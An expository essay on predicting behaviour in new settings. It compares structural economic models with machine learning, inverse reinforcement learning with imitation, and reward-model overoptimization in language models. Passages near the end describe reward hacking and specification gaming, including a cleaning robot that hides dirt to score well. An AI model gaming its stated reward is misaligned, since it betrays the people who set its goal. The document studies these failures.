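In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018) compared methods by the quality of their recommendations. They imagined a planner in Morocco who must decide which children to offer payments for attending school. The planner has the results of Mexico's Progresa experiment and data on Moroccan children who received no payments. The researchers then scored each method's recommendations using an actual randomized experiment in Morocco.

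The score includes both the gain in enrolment and the cost of the payments. A year of schooling is worth about $1,000 in later earnings, and paying a child aged 10 or over costs $150 a year. Among ten-year-old boys in Mexico, payments raised enrolment from 96% to 97%. That gain is worth about $10 per boy, but the government would pay almost every boy $150. Among 14-year-old boys, enrolment rose from 60% to 74%, a gain worth $140 per boy for about $111 per boy in payments.

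| Method | Share of children it would pay | Score relative to the age-and-sex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Apply Mexican effects by age and sex | 13% | – |
| Dynamic structural model | 0.1% | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Random forest on the Mexican data | 38% | −1.8 points |
| Static structural model with a flexible form | 45% | −4.6 points |
| Pay everyone | 100% | −6.5 points |

(A point is one percentage point of enrolment, averaged over all children and net of cost.)

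The results are more mixed than Andrews and colleagues suggest when they cite this work as showing that structural models give better policy advice than black-box methods. A simple table of averages by age and sex did as well as the dynamic model, and the other structural model did worse than the forest. The dynamic model's score also came from recommending payments to almost nobody, which was nearly right because the programme was barely worth its cost for any child. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the forest picked up features peculiar to the Mexican programme, and that the static model's flexible component was too volatile. Excess flexibility seems to have done more harm here than the lack of a theory. The results, which Gechter and colleagues call preliminary, cover only one pair of countries, although the team had prepared data for seven programmes.

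### Networks that learn a theory first

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on data simulated from an economic theory. They then adjusted it using real data, in small steps and stopping early, so that its predictions would depart from the theory only where there was good evidence for doing so in the data.

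They applied this to options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell at a fixed price. They first trained the network on 800,000 prices simulated with the Black–Scholes formula of 1973, which economists have long known to be inaccurate. They then trained it on three months of real prices and used it to predict the next three, repeating this from 2001 to 2023. Its typical error was 32% as large as that of an identical network without the theory, and 9% as large as that of the Heston model, a more realistic successor to Black–Scholes. Its advantage over the plain network grew when markets were volatile and when new observations differed from the training data.

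These figures also imply that the plain network's error was less than a third of the Heston model's. A flexible method can therefore beat a structural one in a new period, at least when it has plenty of recent data. Structural models may still be better at predicting responses. *Deep Structural Estimation* (2021) found that two structural models beat a random forest at hedging, where a trader needs to know how much an option's price will move when the share price does.

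Chen and colleagues used an artificial example to find out when a wrong theory does harm. The true relationship was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + noise,

and the theory shrank the x₁x₂ term or left it out. They trained networks only on points close to the origin and tested them farther away. The theory-trained network did better in nearly every case. It lost only when the theory missed almost all of the x₁x₂ term and the real data were plentiful and fairly free of noise. When the test points came from the same region as the training points, a bad theory did harm more often.

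Researchers disagree about how to mix theory and data. Pooling simulated and real option prices for training did not help the plain network. But *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) uses training batches of 90% simulated and 10% real data, because a few hundred quarters of real data would barely change a network that had already learned the theory. *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* (2026) imposes only some implications of theory while the network adapts, for example that an option to buy can't become more valuable when its fixed price rises.

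The option results support the use of theory more than the use of estimated preferences. Black–Scholes derives prices from the absence of riskless profits, and its formula does not include the buyer's attitude to risk.

### Large models of human choice

If flexible methods fail mainly on unfamiliar options, training them on far more settings could help. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues built Centaur by further training a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a task with two, or moved to logical reasoning, which the training experiments had not covered.

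Critics doubt that Centaur predicts behaviour by modelling how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and co-authors reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to keep giving the same answer. Centaur often still predicted what the original participants had chosen, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in their earlier choices than on understanding the task. Such patterns can legitimately aid prediction, but a government planning a new policy has no earlier choices under that policy to use.

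### New people and new policies

Valuing a two-prize lottery is a narrow test. It doesn't require people to search for a school, guess what a central bank will do, or react to a rival's prices, and several of the worst forecasting failures described earlier came from behaviour of this kind. The random forest and kernel regression were also off-the-shelf methods with default settings, trained on one pool at a time, and much less capable than the best current systems.

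Predicting the behaviour of a new group of people also differs from predicting behaviour under a new policy. Andrews and colleagues explain how to extend their method to policy forecasts by replacing each of the 44 pools with a pair of samples, one from before an intervention and one from after. The mathematics would still hold, but they note that it is hard to obtain enough such pairs. Holdout tests of structural models come closest to this design, but most involve only one policy and few include a machine-learning model for comparison.

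Evidence from cash transfers suggests that differences between populations can matter more for prediction than differences between policies. Maeba (2022) predicted how payments conditional on school attendance would affect enrolment in Morocco, once using evidence on the same kind of payment in Malawi and once using evidence on a different Moroccan policy, in which the government labelled payments as help with schooling but did not make them conditional. The prediction based on Moroccan evidence was more accurate. However, the two Moroccan policies were quite similar, and the comparison covers only one pair of countries. *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023) makes predictions using cash-transfer experiments in five countries. But only some of those programmes made payments conditional on attendance, so errors in predicting effects in a new country could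 come from differences in the population, the policy or both.

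## Inferring rewards versus copying behaviour

Engineers sometimes want a machine to do a job as a skilled person would, and have recordings of that person at work but no formula for doing the job well. Imitation learning trains the machine to copy the recorded behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Machine-learning researchers call this rule a policy, a different sense of the word from government policy.) Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the person's reward function, the counterpart of a utility function. The machine then computes which actions earn the most reward.

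A copied rule is like a reduced form in the textbook sense, because it relates behaviour to circumstances without modelling the reasons for it. An inferred reward is like the preferences in a structural model, and the case for inferring it is much the same as the case for estimating them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made that case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them as calling the reward function, rather than the policy, a task's "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Lucas's critique as a reason to look for the demonstrator's actual reward, not just any reward that reproduces the behaviour.

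### A robot and a moved wall

In a simple example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid whose centre square is solid. It starts in the middle of the bottom row and has to reach the middle of the top row, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. In each square it can try to move up, down, left or right, and it stays put if something is in the way. Going around the centre on either side would take four moves, but a wall between the bottom right square and the one above it blocks the right-hand route. The demonstrator therefore goes left, up, up and right.

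Someone then moves the wall to the other side, just above the bottom left corner. A robot that copies the demonstrator goes left and pushes against the wall for ever. A robot with the correct reward and an updated map can replan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand route is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the left-hand route is worth nothing, so this robot goes right.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger version of this test, in which the way round a wall in a maze switched from the left to the right. In a second test, they taught a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled two of its legs. Copied behaviour failed in both tests. The best version of their own method learned a reward that got the disabled ant to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs. This ant scored 130, compared with −59 for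 the copied behaviour and 316 for an ant trained on the true reward. The other versions of inverse reinforcement learning they tried could not get the ant to move forward. Those versions also failed to reach the goal reliably in the maze, because the rewards they inferred favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

### Rewards that fit but don't transfer

The failures come from an ambiguity that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

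r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor (economists' β). This is the shift that hid the hotel's true profits, with the sign reversed, and it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

In this form the change is harmless in any environment, because the reward depends on the state that the machine actually reaches. But many methods infer a reward that depends only on the state and the action. If T(s,a) is the state to which action a led in the original environment, the reward they infer may be

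r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s).

This reward has the old environment built into it. Suppose Φ is 10 in the middle square on the left side of the grid and zero everywhere else. The robot then gets 9 for trying to move up from the bottom left corner. On its next move it loses 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the two cancel and the demonstrator's route is still the best.

Once the wall blocks the way up from that corner, the robot still earns 9 for trying to move up, but it never reaches the square where it would lose the 10. Its best plan is to push against the wall forever and collect 9 each time. The inferred reward explained the demonstrations perfectly, yet it leads to the same failure as copying. If the robot earned the 9 for arriving in the middle square instead of for trying to move up, pushing would earn nothing and it would go right.

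Fu and colleagues found this problem when they let the reward depend on the action. Their method recovered how much worse each action was than the best one in the original environment, and optimizing such a reward mostly means copying the demonstrator. In a test with 16 states and new transition probabilities, this reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

Their remedy was to make the reward depend only on the current state, which removes the troublesome term. In the same test, the restricted reward did as well as the true one. The guarantee holds if the true reward also depends only on the state, but that condition fails in tasks that penalise effort. On a benchmark with a simulated running cheetah and an unchanged environment, the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

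### Watching the demonstrator in different environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can also rule out false rewards. With the wall on the left, the demonstrator goes right, which a reward of 9 for pushing against the wall can't explain. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. They assume that the demonstrator follows a logit formula, as in a dynamic discrete choice model, and has the same reward in both environments. The environments must also differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factor.

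Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a condition that researchers can check to see whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. With n states, there are 2n unknown potentials, one for each state in each environment. Both environments must imply the same reward, which gives one equation for each state-action pair. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one number free.

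The grid fails this test because seeing the demonstrator with the wall in both places shows only that the potential must be equal on the two sides of each gap the wall has closed. The potential could still be 10 in the top left corner and zero elsewhere. If the wall then moves to just below that corner, the robot will again earn 9 for each push. The researchers' own grid world of 100 squares passed the test. Its two environments differed only in how often the robot moved at random to a neighbouring square (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other), but this changed the effect of every action.

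Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of environments can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the demonstrator does. A bonus on every sunny day, for example, would never change anyone's behaviour, so no demonstration could reveal it, and a machine that got it wrong would still behave well. The researchers therefore gave a second condition, which shows when every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the best behaviour in a particular new one. A standard model of a firm's investment failed the first condition but met the second. The observed firms faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and their behaviour was enough to predict what a firm would do at 0.6. Economists similarly check whether a forecast depends on payoffs that the data don't determine.

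### Limited demonstrations

These results assume that researchers know exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed what can go wrong when researchers have only a limited number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, and the demonstrator values only the second. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. The demonstrator therefore acts almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign fits the behaviour nearly as well as the true one. The rank condition holds, but a machine that uses the reversed reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

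They replaced the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how much the two environments differ in the potential terms they leave open. It is zero when the rank condition fails. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of the best possible performance under the inferred reward, the machine's loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ depend on the problem and on how randomly the demonstrator acts. Reducing θ from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 91 times as large. The constants also tend to make the bound large, but it describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the researchers' grid-world tests, rewards did transfer better when the angle was larger.

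The discount factor may also be unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined a small problem with two demonstrators whose discount factors differed and were unknown to the researchers. About 40% of the rewards that fitted the behaviour generalized poorly to new tasks.

With demonstrations from just one environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour could guarantee transfer only to similar environments. For larger changes, engineers have to choose among rewards that fit equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three approaches. Many methods pick one of the rewards arbitrarily, with no guarantee that it is close to the true one. A more cautious approach is to choose the behaviour whose largest possible loss is smallest, but this can be hard to compute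 and may give up a lot of performance to guard against unlikely rewards. The third approach is to minimize the average loss, which is easy once the average reward is known, because the behaviour with the smallest average loss is also the best for the average reward.

Averaging over rewards requires weights, however. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some behaviours more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli chose weights that avoid this. Their choice is sensible when nothing else is known, but it provides no evidence about what a particular demonstrator wants.

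### Choosing which environments to observe

If engineers can easily change the environment, for example by moving objects in a robotics laboratory, they can choose the environments in which they watch the demonstrator. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for making this choice. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

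The method assumes that the demonstrator follows the logit formula, that researchers know how random the choices are, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the set of environments is finite. Under these assumptions, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the first phase, the rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. A new environment can bring a further loss that more demonstrations won't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

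Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and they then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. In some sets, all the environments differed from one another by about the same amount, while other sets mixed similar environments with very different ones.

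| Method | Worst loss (×100), evenly different set | Worst loss (×100), unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward inference, choosing after a first cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward inference, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
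| Imitation designed for several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Choosing environments helped most when some were much more alike than others, because cycling through them all wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, the method that chose from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the robot couldn't reach any goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than the others.

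The version without a first cycle did best, but the guarantee applies only to the version that includes it. Villin and colleagues think the first phase in their tests was longer than necessary. All of these problems are tiny compared with driving or writing. The demonstrators were also computer programs that followed the assumed formula exactly.

### Inferring the reward and planning together

Engineers usually infer a reward first and then plan as if it were correct, so mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Hao, van der Laan and colleagues proposed solving both problems at once. Their coupled minimax method searches for a reward and a plan that together satisfy the equations of the old and new environments. To a first approximation, errors left over from fitting the old environment's equations then don't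 affect the new plan, but errors in the estimated transition probabilities still do.

The guarantees require the demonstrator to follow a logit-type formula, and the main analysis treats that behaviour as known. The data must cover the situations that matter in the new environment, and the set of functions the method searches must include the correct ones. Under these conditions, the bound on the squared error of the estimated values falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the bound requires four times as much data from both environments. Coupling doesn't always perform better in small samples, because the joint problem is larger.

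The researchers tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. They changed how patients responded, then used 2,500 episodes of expert treatment from the old environment and 25,000 episodes without expert demonstrations from the new one. In the main test, coupling cut the average squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7. But the loss from following the resulting treatment plan fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, or about 2%, because the two-step method ranked the treatments nearly as well despite badly misjudging their value.

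The method also needs researchers to fix part of the reward in advance, here the reward for giving no treatment. This is the same kind of assumption as setting the hotel's scrap value to zero, which reversed the predicted effect of the motorway. Hao and colleagues study how errors spread after researchers have fixed this reward, so their guarantees don't show whether the chosen value is right.

### The case for imitation

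Inferring rewards has little advantage over copying behaviour when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a machine until a second program can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. They called the difference negligible on four standard tasks where the environment didn't change. The undamaged ant scored 1,239 with an inferred reward and 1,359 with imitation.

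Imitation also doesn't need a theory of how the demonstrator's choices relate to the reward. Suppose both routes through the grid are open but the demonstrator doesn't know about the one on the right. Behaviour cloning learns to go left, which works as well for the robot as it did for the demonstrator. A method that assumes the demonstrator knows both routes will infer that something on the left is worth having, and a robot that optimizes this reward may put great effort into getting it.

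Villin and colleagues' comparison favours imitation more than one might expect, given that the demonstrators satisfied every assumption of reward inference. With demonstrations from one environment, behaviour cloning had a smaller worst loss than reward inference on both kinds of set, presumably because planning with a partly undetermined reward can lead a machine to pursue parts of it that the demonstrations never supported. In the evenly different sets, using several environments reduced imitation's loss from 15.05 to 4.91, and switching to reward inference with each environment in turn reduced it only to 3.15, so most of the improvement seems to have come from more varied demonstrations.

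In the unevenly different sets, the imitation method designed for several environments did worse than cloning from one. A copied rule has to work in every new environment, and there may be no such rule if the right action depends on where the walls are. A machine with an inferred reward can make a new plan for each environment, but only if it knows that environment's transition probabilities.

Copying also has limits in language models, which learn much of their behaviour from examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and co-authors at the AI company Anthropic tested several kinds of training on older versions of the company's model Claude. Training on cases similar to a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a situation very different from the tests, cut its misbehaviour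 on one test that used fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. The results suggest that examples which include the reasons for an action can carry over to new situations better than examples chosen to resemble the test. They don't favour inverse reinforcement learning over imitation, because none of this training inferred a reward function from behaviour.

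## What goes wrong when an inferred reward is optimized

Economists usually use estimated preferences to predict what people will do, whereas a machine with an inferred reward searches for the actions that maximize it. An estimate can be good enough for prediction and still cause harm when a machine optimizes it. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit smokes on 80% of the occasions when he could. In a logit model of his choices, the utility of smoking is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than that of abstaining. An economist can use this number to predict how much he will smoke next week, and will probably be right, but a machine that takes it as his reward will keep him supplied with cigarettes even though he wants to quit.

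Searching also makes small errors matter more. In the commuting example, a model that counts only travel time might forecast the ridership of one proposed train quite well. But if a machine uses the same model to design the line, the highest-scoring train skips every station on the way, because the model ignores where people need to get on.

### Choosing the best-looking option

Suppose all the available options are equally good, and the estimated value of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a machine picks the option with the highest of 10 estimates, that estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. With 100 options the average error is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It resembles Leamer's complaint about researchers who try many specifications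 and publish the one they like.

Searching still helps if the options really differ in value. If the true values and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 10 options has an estimated value about 2.2 above the average option and a true value 1.1 above it. For the best-looking of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Half of the apparent advantage is error, because errors account for half of the variance in the estimates. The machine's choice falls short of its estimate, but it keeps improving as the search widens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if all errors were like this, a higher estimate would always mean a higher true value on average.

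### Errors where there are no data

A wider search can make the outcome worse when the errors grow outside the range of the data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a written answer's length. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers in the training data have 100 to 300 words, and that quality rises from 1 to 3 points over this range. A model that learns to add a point for every 100 words will give a 1,000-word answer a score of 10. If padding actually lowers quality by a point for every 100 words beyond 300, the answer's true quality is −4, worse than any answer in the data.

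This error affects all long answers in the same way, unlike random noise, and more data on short answers won't reveal it. The search also selects long answers, because they score highest.

A low average error is little protection. Suppose that the best answer to a question is one that a language model gives only once in 100 attempts. A scoring rule could be exactly right about all the other answers and wrong by a full point about this one, and its mean squared error would be only 0.01. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that no method of choosing an answer can guarantee a loss smaller than

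¼ √(C × mean squared error),

where C measures how rarely the language model gives the good answers. In this example C is 100, so the smallest loss that any method can guarantee is at least 0.25.

### Evidence from language models

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model estimates scores that explain their choices, usually with the logit formula for two options. The reward model is a random utility model in which a neural network replaces the weights on time and money. The developers then either train the language model to produce high-scoring answers or use best-of-N, generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

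Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this optimization goes further. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its comparisons. When they optimized a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is gone. They chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on up to 60,000. The experiment leaves out one source of error, which is that people's comparisons may not reflect what they really want.

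*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used questions with known answers, so they could check whether each selected answer was correct. A small language model generated up to 512 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the selected answer was correct.

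| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with a penalty for unfamiliar answers, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the reasoning test, accuracy was nine-tenths lower when the reward model chose from 512 answers than when it chose from the number that gave the highest accuracy. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer, which did better than the reward model on both of the harder tests. The reward model seems to have been a poor guide to those questions from the start, and searching through more answers made its errors much more harmful.

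More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so a machine can't use them to find anything better than the best of 2M draws. If every comparison is relevant to every question, the largest possible gain is about √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2.

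Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the judgements were noise-free. For the smallest reward model, the logarithm itself fitted almost as well. The theory also implies that N can safely grow only in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. They have not yet tested the theory with human judges.

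### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

More data would not have helped the machine that served the smoker, because it was built on the wrong assumption that he mostly does what is best for him. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that the usual logit-type assumption leads to the right behaviour only if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other. The machine can't reliably infer both the smoker's wishes and his weaknesses from what he does, because a man who loves smoking and a man who hates it but can't resist may behave identically. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two, even if the machine is designed to favour simpler explanations. It needs other evidence, such as what the man says when asked.

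Much smaller mistakes can also distort an inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all possible behaviours in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

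The reason is that an inferred reward can contain potentials, which cancel at only one discount factor. Suppose the reward adds 950 for entering a certain state and imposes a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two cancel exactly. With 0.94, the discounted penalty is only 940, so the machine gains 10 on each visit, which could easily outweigh the real goal.

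By comparison, it is harmless to misjudge how random the demonstrator's choices are, because the error multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant and leaves the best plan unchanged.

These are worst cases, and a researcher who can rule out extreme rewards may do much better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. Villin and colleagues give a more favourable guarantee for slightly mistaken demonstrators, that the machine will do about as well as the demonstrator, but they assume the demonstrator acts on a reward close to the true one. Skalse and Abate argue that behaviour can be almost right while the reward that best explains it is far off.

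### Staying close to observed behaviour

The most common remedy is to limit how far the machine may depart from behaviour in the data, for example by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping the optimization early. It prevented some of the damage but did not raise the true score at a given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

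Limiting divergence from the demonstrator does the most harm when the environment has changed. If someone blocks the left route around the grid, the robot whose demonstrator always went left has to go right. Its divergence from the demonstrator would then be infinite, so any finite limit forbids the move. If the demonstrator had gone right 1% of the time, the divergence at that choice would be ln 100, or about 4.6, which a strict limit would still rule out. A limit strict enough to prevent bad surprises can therefore stop the robot from adapting to a changed environment, which is the main reason for inferring a reward.

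Yu and colleagues penalize individual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When it predicts badly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they lower its score. This kept most of the benefit of the search on school mathematics, the only test whose questions they had used to train the second network. They criticize an alternative from Huang and colleagues, which provably doesn't deteriorate as N grows, for rejecting unusual answers that are better. Their own penalty presumably lowers the scores of some better answers too, since an answer can be unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

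Developers can also collect new judgements on the optimized model's answers and retrain the reward model. This supplies missing data, but each round requires further human work. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gains diminish with each round.

### Planning with several possible rewards

A machine can consider all the rewards that fit the data instead of relying on one, but two cautious rules for choosing an action can then disagree. Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual road, which scores 1 under every such reward, or a new road, which scores 5 if the demonstrator avoided it only because it was closed and 0 if the demonstrator disliked it. Maximizing the lowest possible score favours the usual road. Minimizing the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong road favours the new one, because staying on the usual road could forfeit 4 points, while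 switching could forfeit only 1.

Cautious planning doesn't have to copy the human demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a game-theoretic method, which Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007, can even outperform the demonstrator. But worst-case planning requires a limit on how extreme the rewards can be. Lazzati and Metelli point out that without a limit, the largest possible loss is infinite for every plan, and that it isn't clear how the choice of limit biases the result.

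Their own method plans with the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator always acts optimally. Then, in each state the demonstrator visited, the rescaled average is 1 for every action the demonstrator took and 0 for every other action. In the original environment, the best plan under this average is also best under the true reward.

But in a new environment the machine tends to replay the demonstrator's actions, because averaging over all the possible rewards with so little information comes close to imitation. When someone moves the wall in the grid, the robot still earns 1 each time it tries to go up from the bottom left corner. No other plan can earn more, so it pushes against the wall forever, as the copying robot did.

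The same uncertainty arises when a designer specifies the reward directly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written strategies for a cleaning robot in 20 simulated rooms. Hiding the dirt earned 24.0 points under the stated reward and 0 under the intended one, while putting it in the bin earned 23.9 and 3.6, respectively.

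In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, an approach they called inverse reward design. Suppose the designer considered only rooms with nowhere to hide dirt. In those rooms, a reward for no visible dirt and a reward for dirt in the bin lead to the same behaviour, so the designer could have meant either. In a room with a rug, a cautious robot would use the bin, which scores well under both. The approach requires the robot to know which situations the designer considered, and its list of possible intentions must include the right one. The robot may also refuse to do something new that the designer would have liked.

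### Which econometric practices carry over

Engineers can also use held-out data to test inferred rewards, as economists do with their models, provided that they test the behaviour the machine has chosen. A reward model can score ordinary answers accurately and still misjudge the answer it rates highest out of 512. As with economists' holdout samples, engineers can't use the same environment both to choose between versions and to run the final test.

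Engineers can also use bounds to decide when the machine should switch to a new plan. If the plan's lowest possible value is higher than the highest possible value of the current behaviour, the machine can switch even if the right reward is unknown. Engineers can also check, as economists do with a policy, whether the same behaviour is best under every reward that fits the data after a particular change. Both checks still depend on the assumed model of the demonstrator.

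Ordinary margins of error apply to an option chosen in advance, not to one chosen because its estimate was the highest. Economists usually compare a few proposed policies, such as the three export subsidies in Colombia, and rarely search through thousands. A 95% margin is about 2 standard errors either way, but the highest estimate among 1,000 equally good options is on average 3.2 standard errors above the true value. Statisticians can correct for this by shrinking noisy estimates towards the average, which in the earlier example would turn the estimate of 4.6 into the correct 2.3. But they need to know how large the errors are, which is hardest to judge for options unlike anything in the data.
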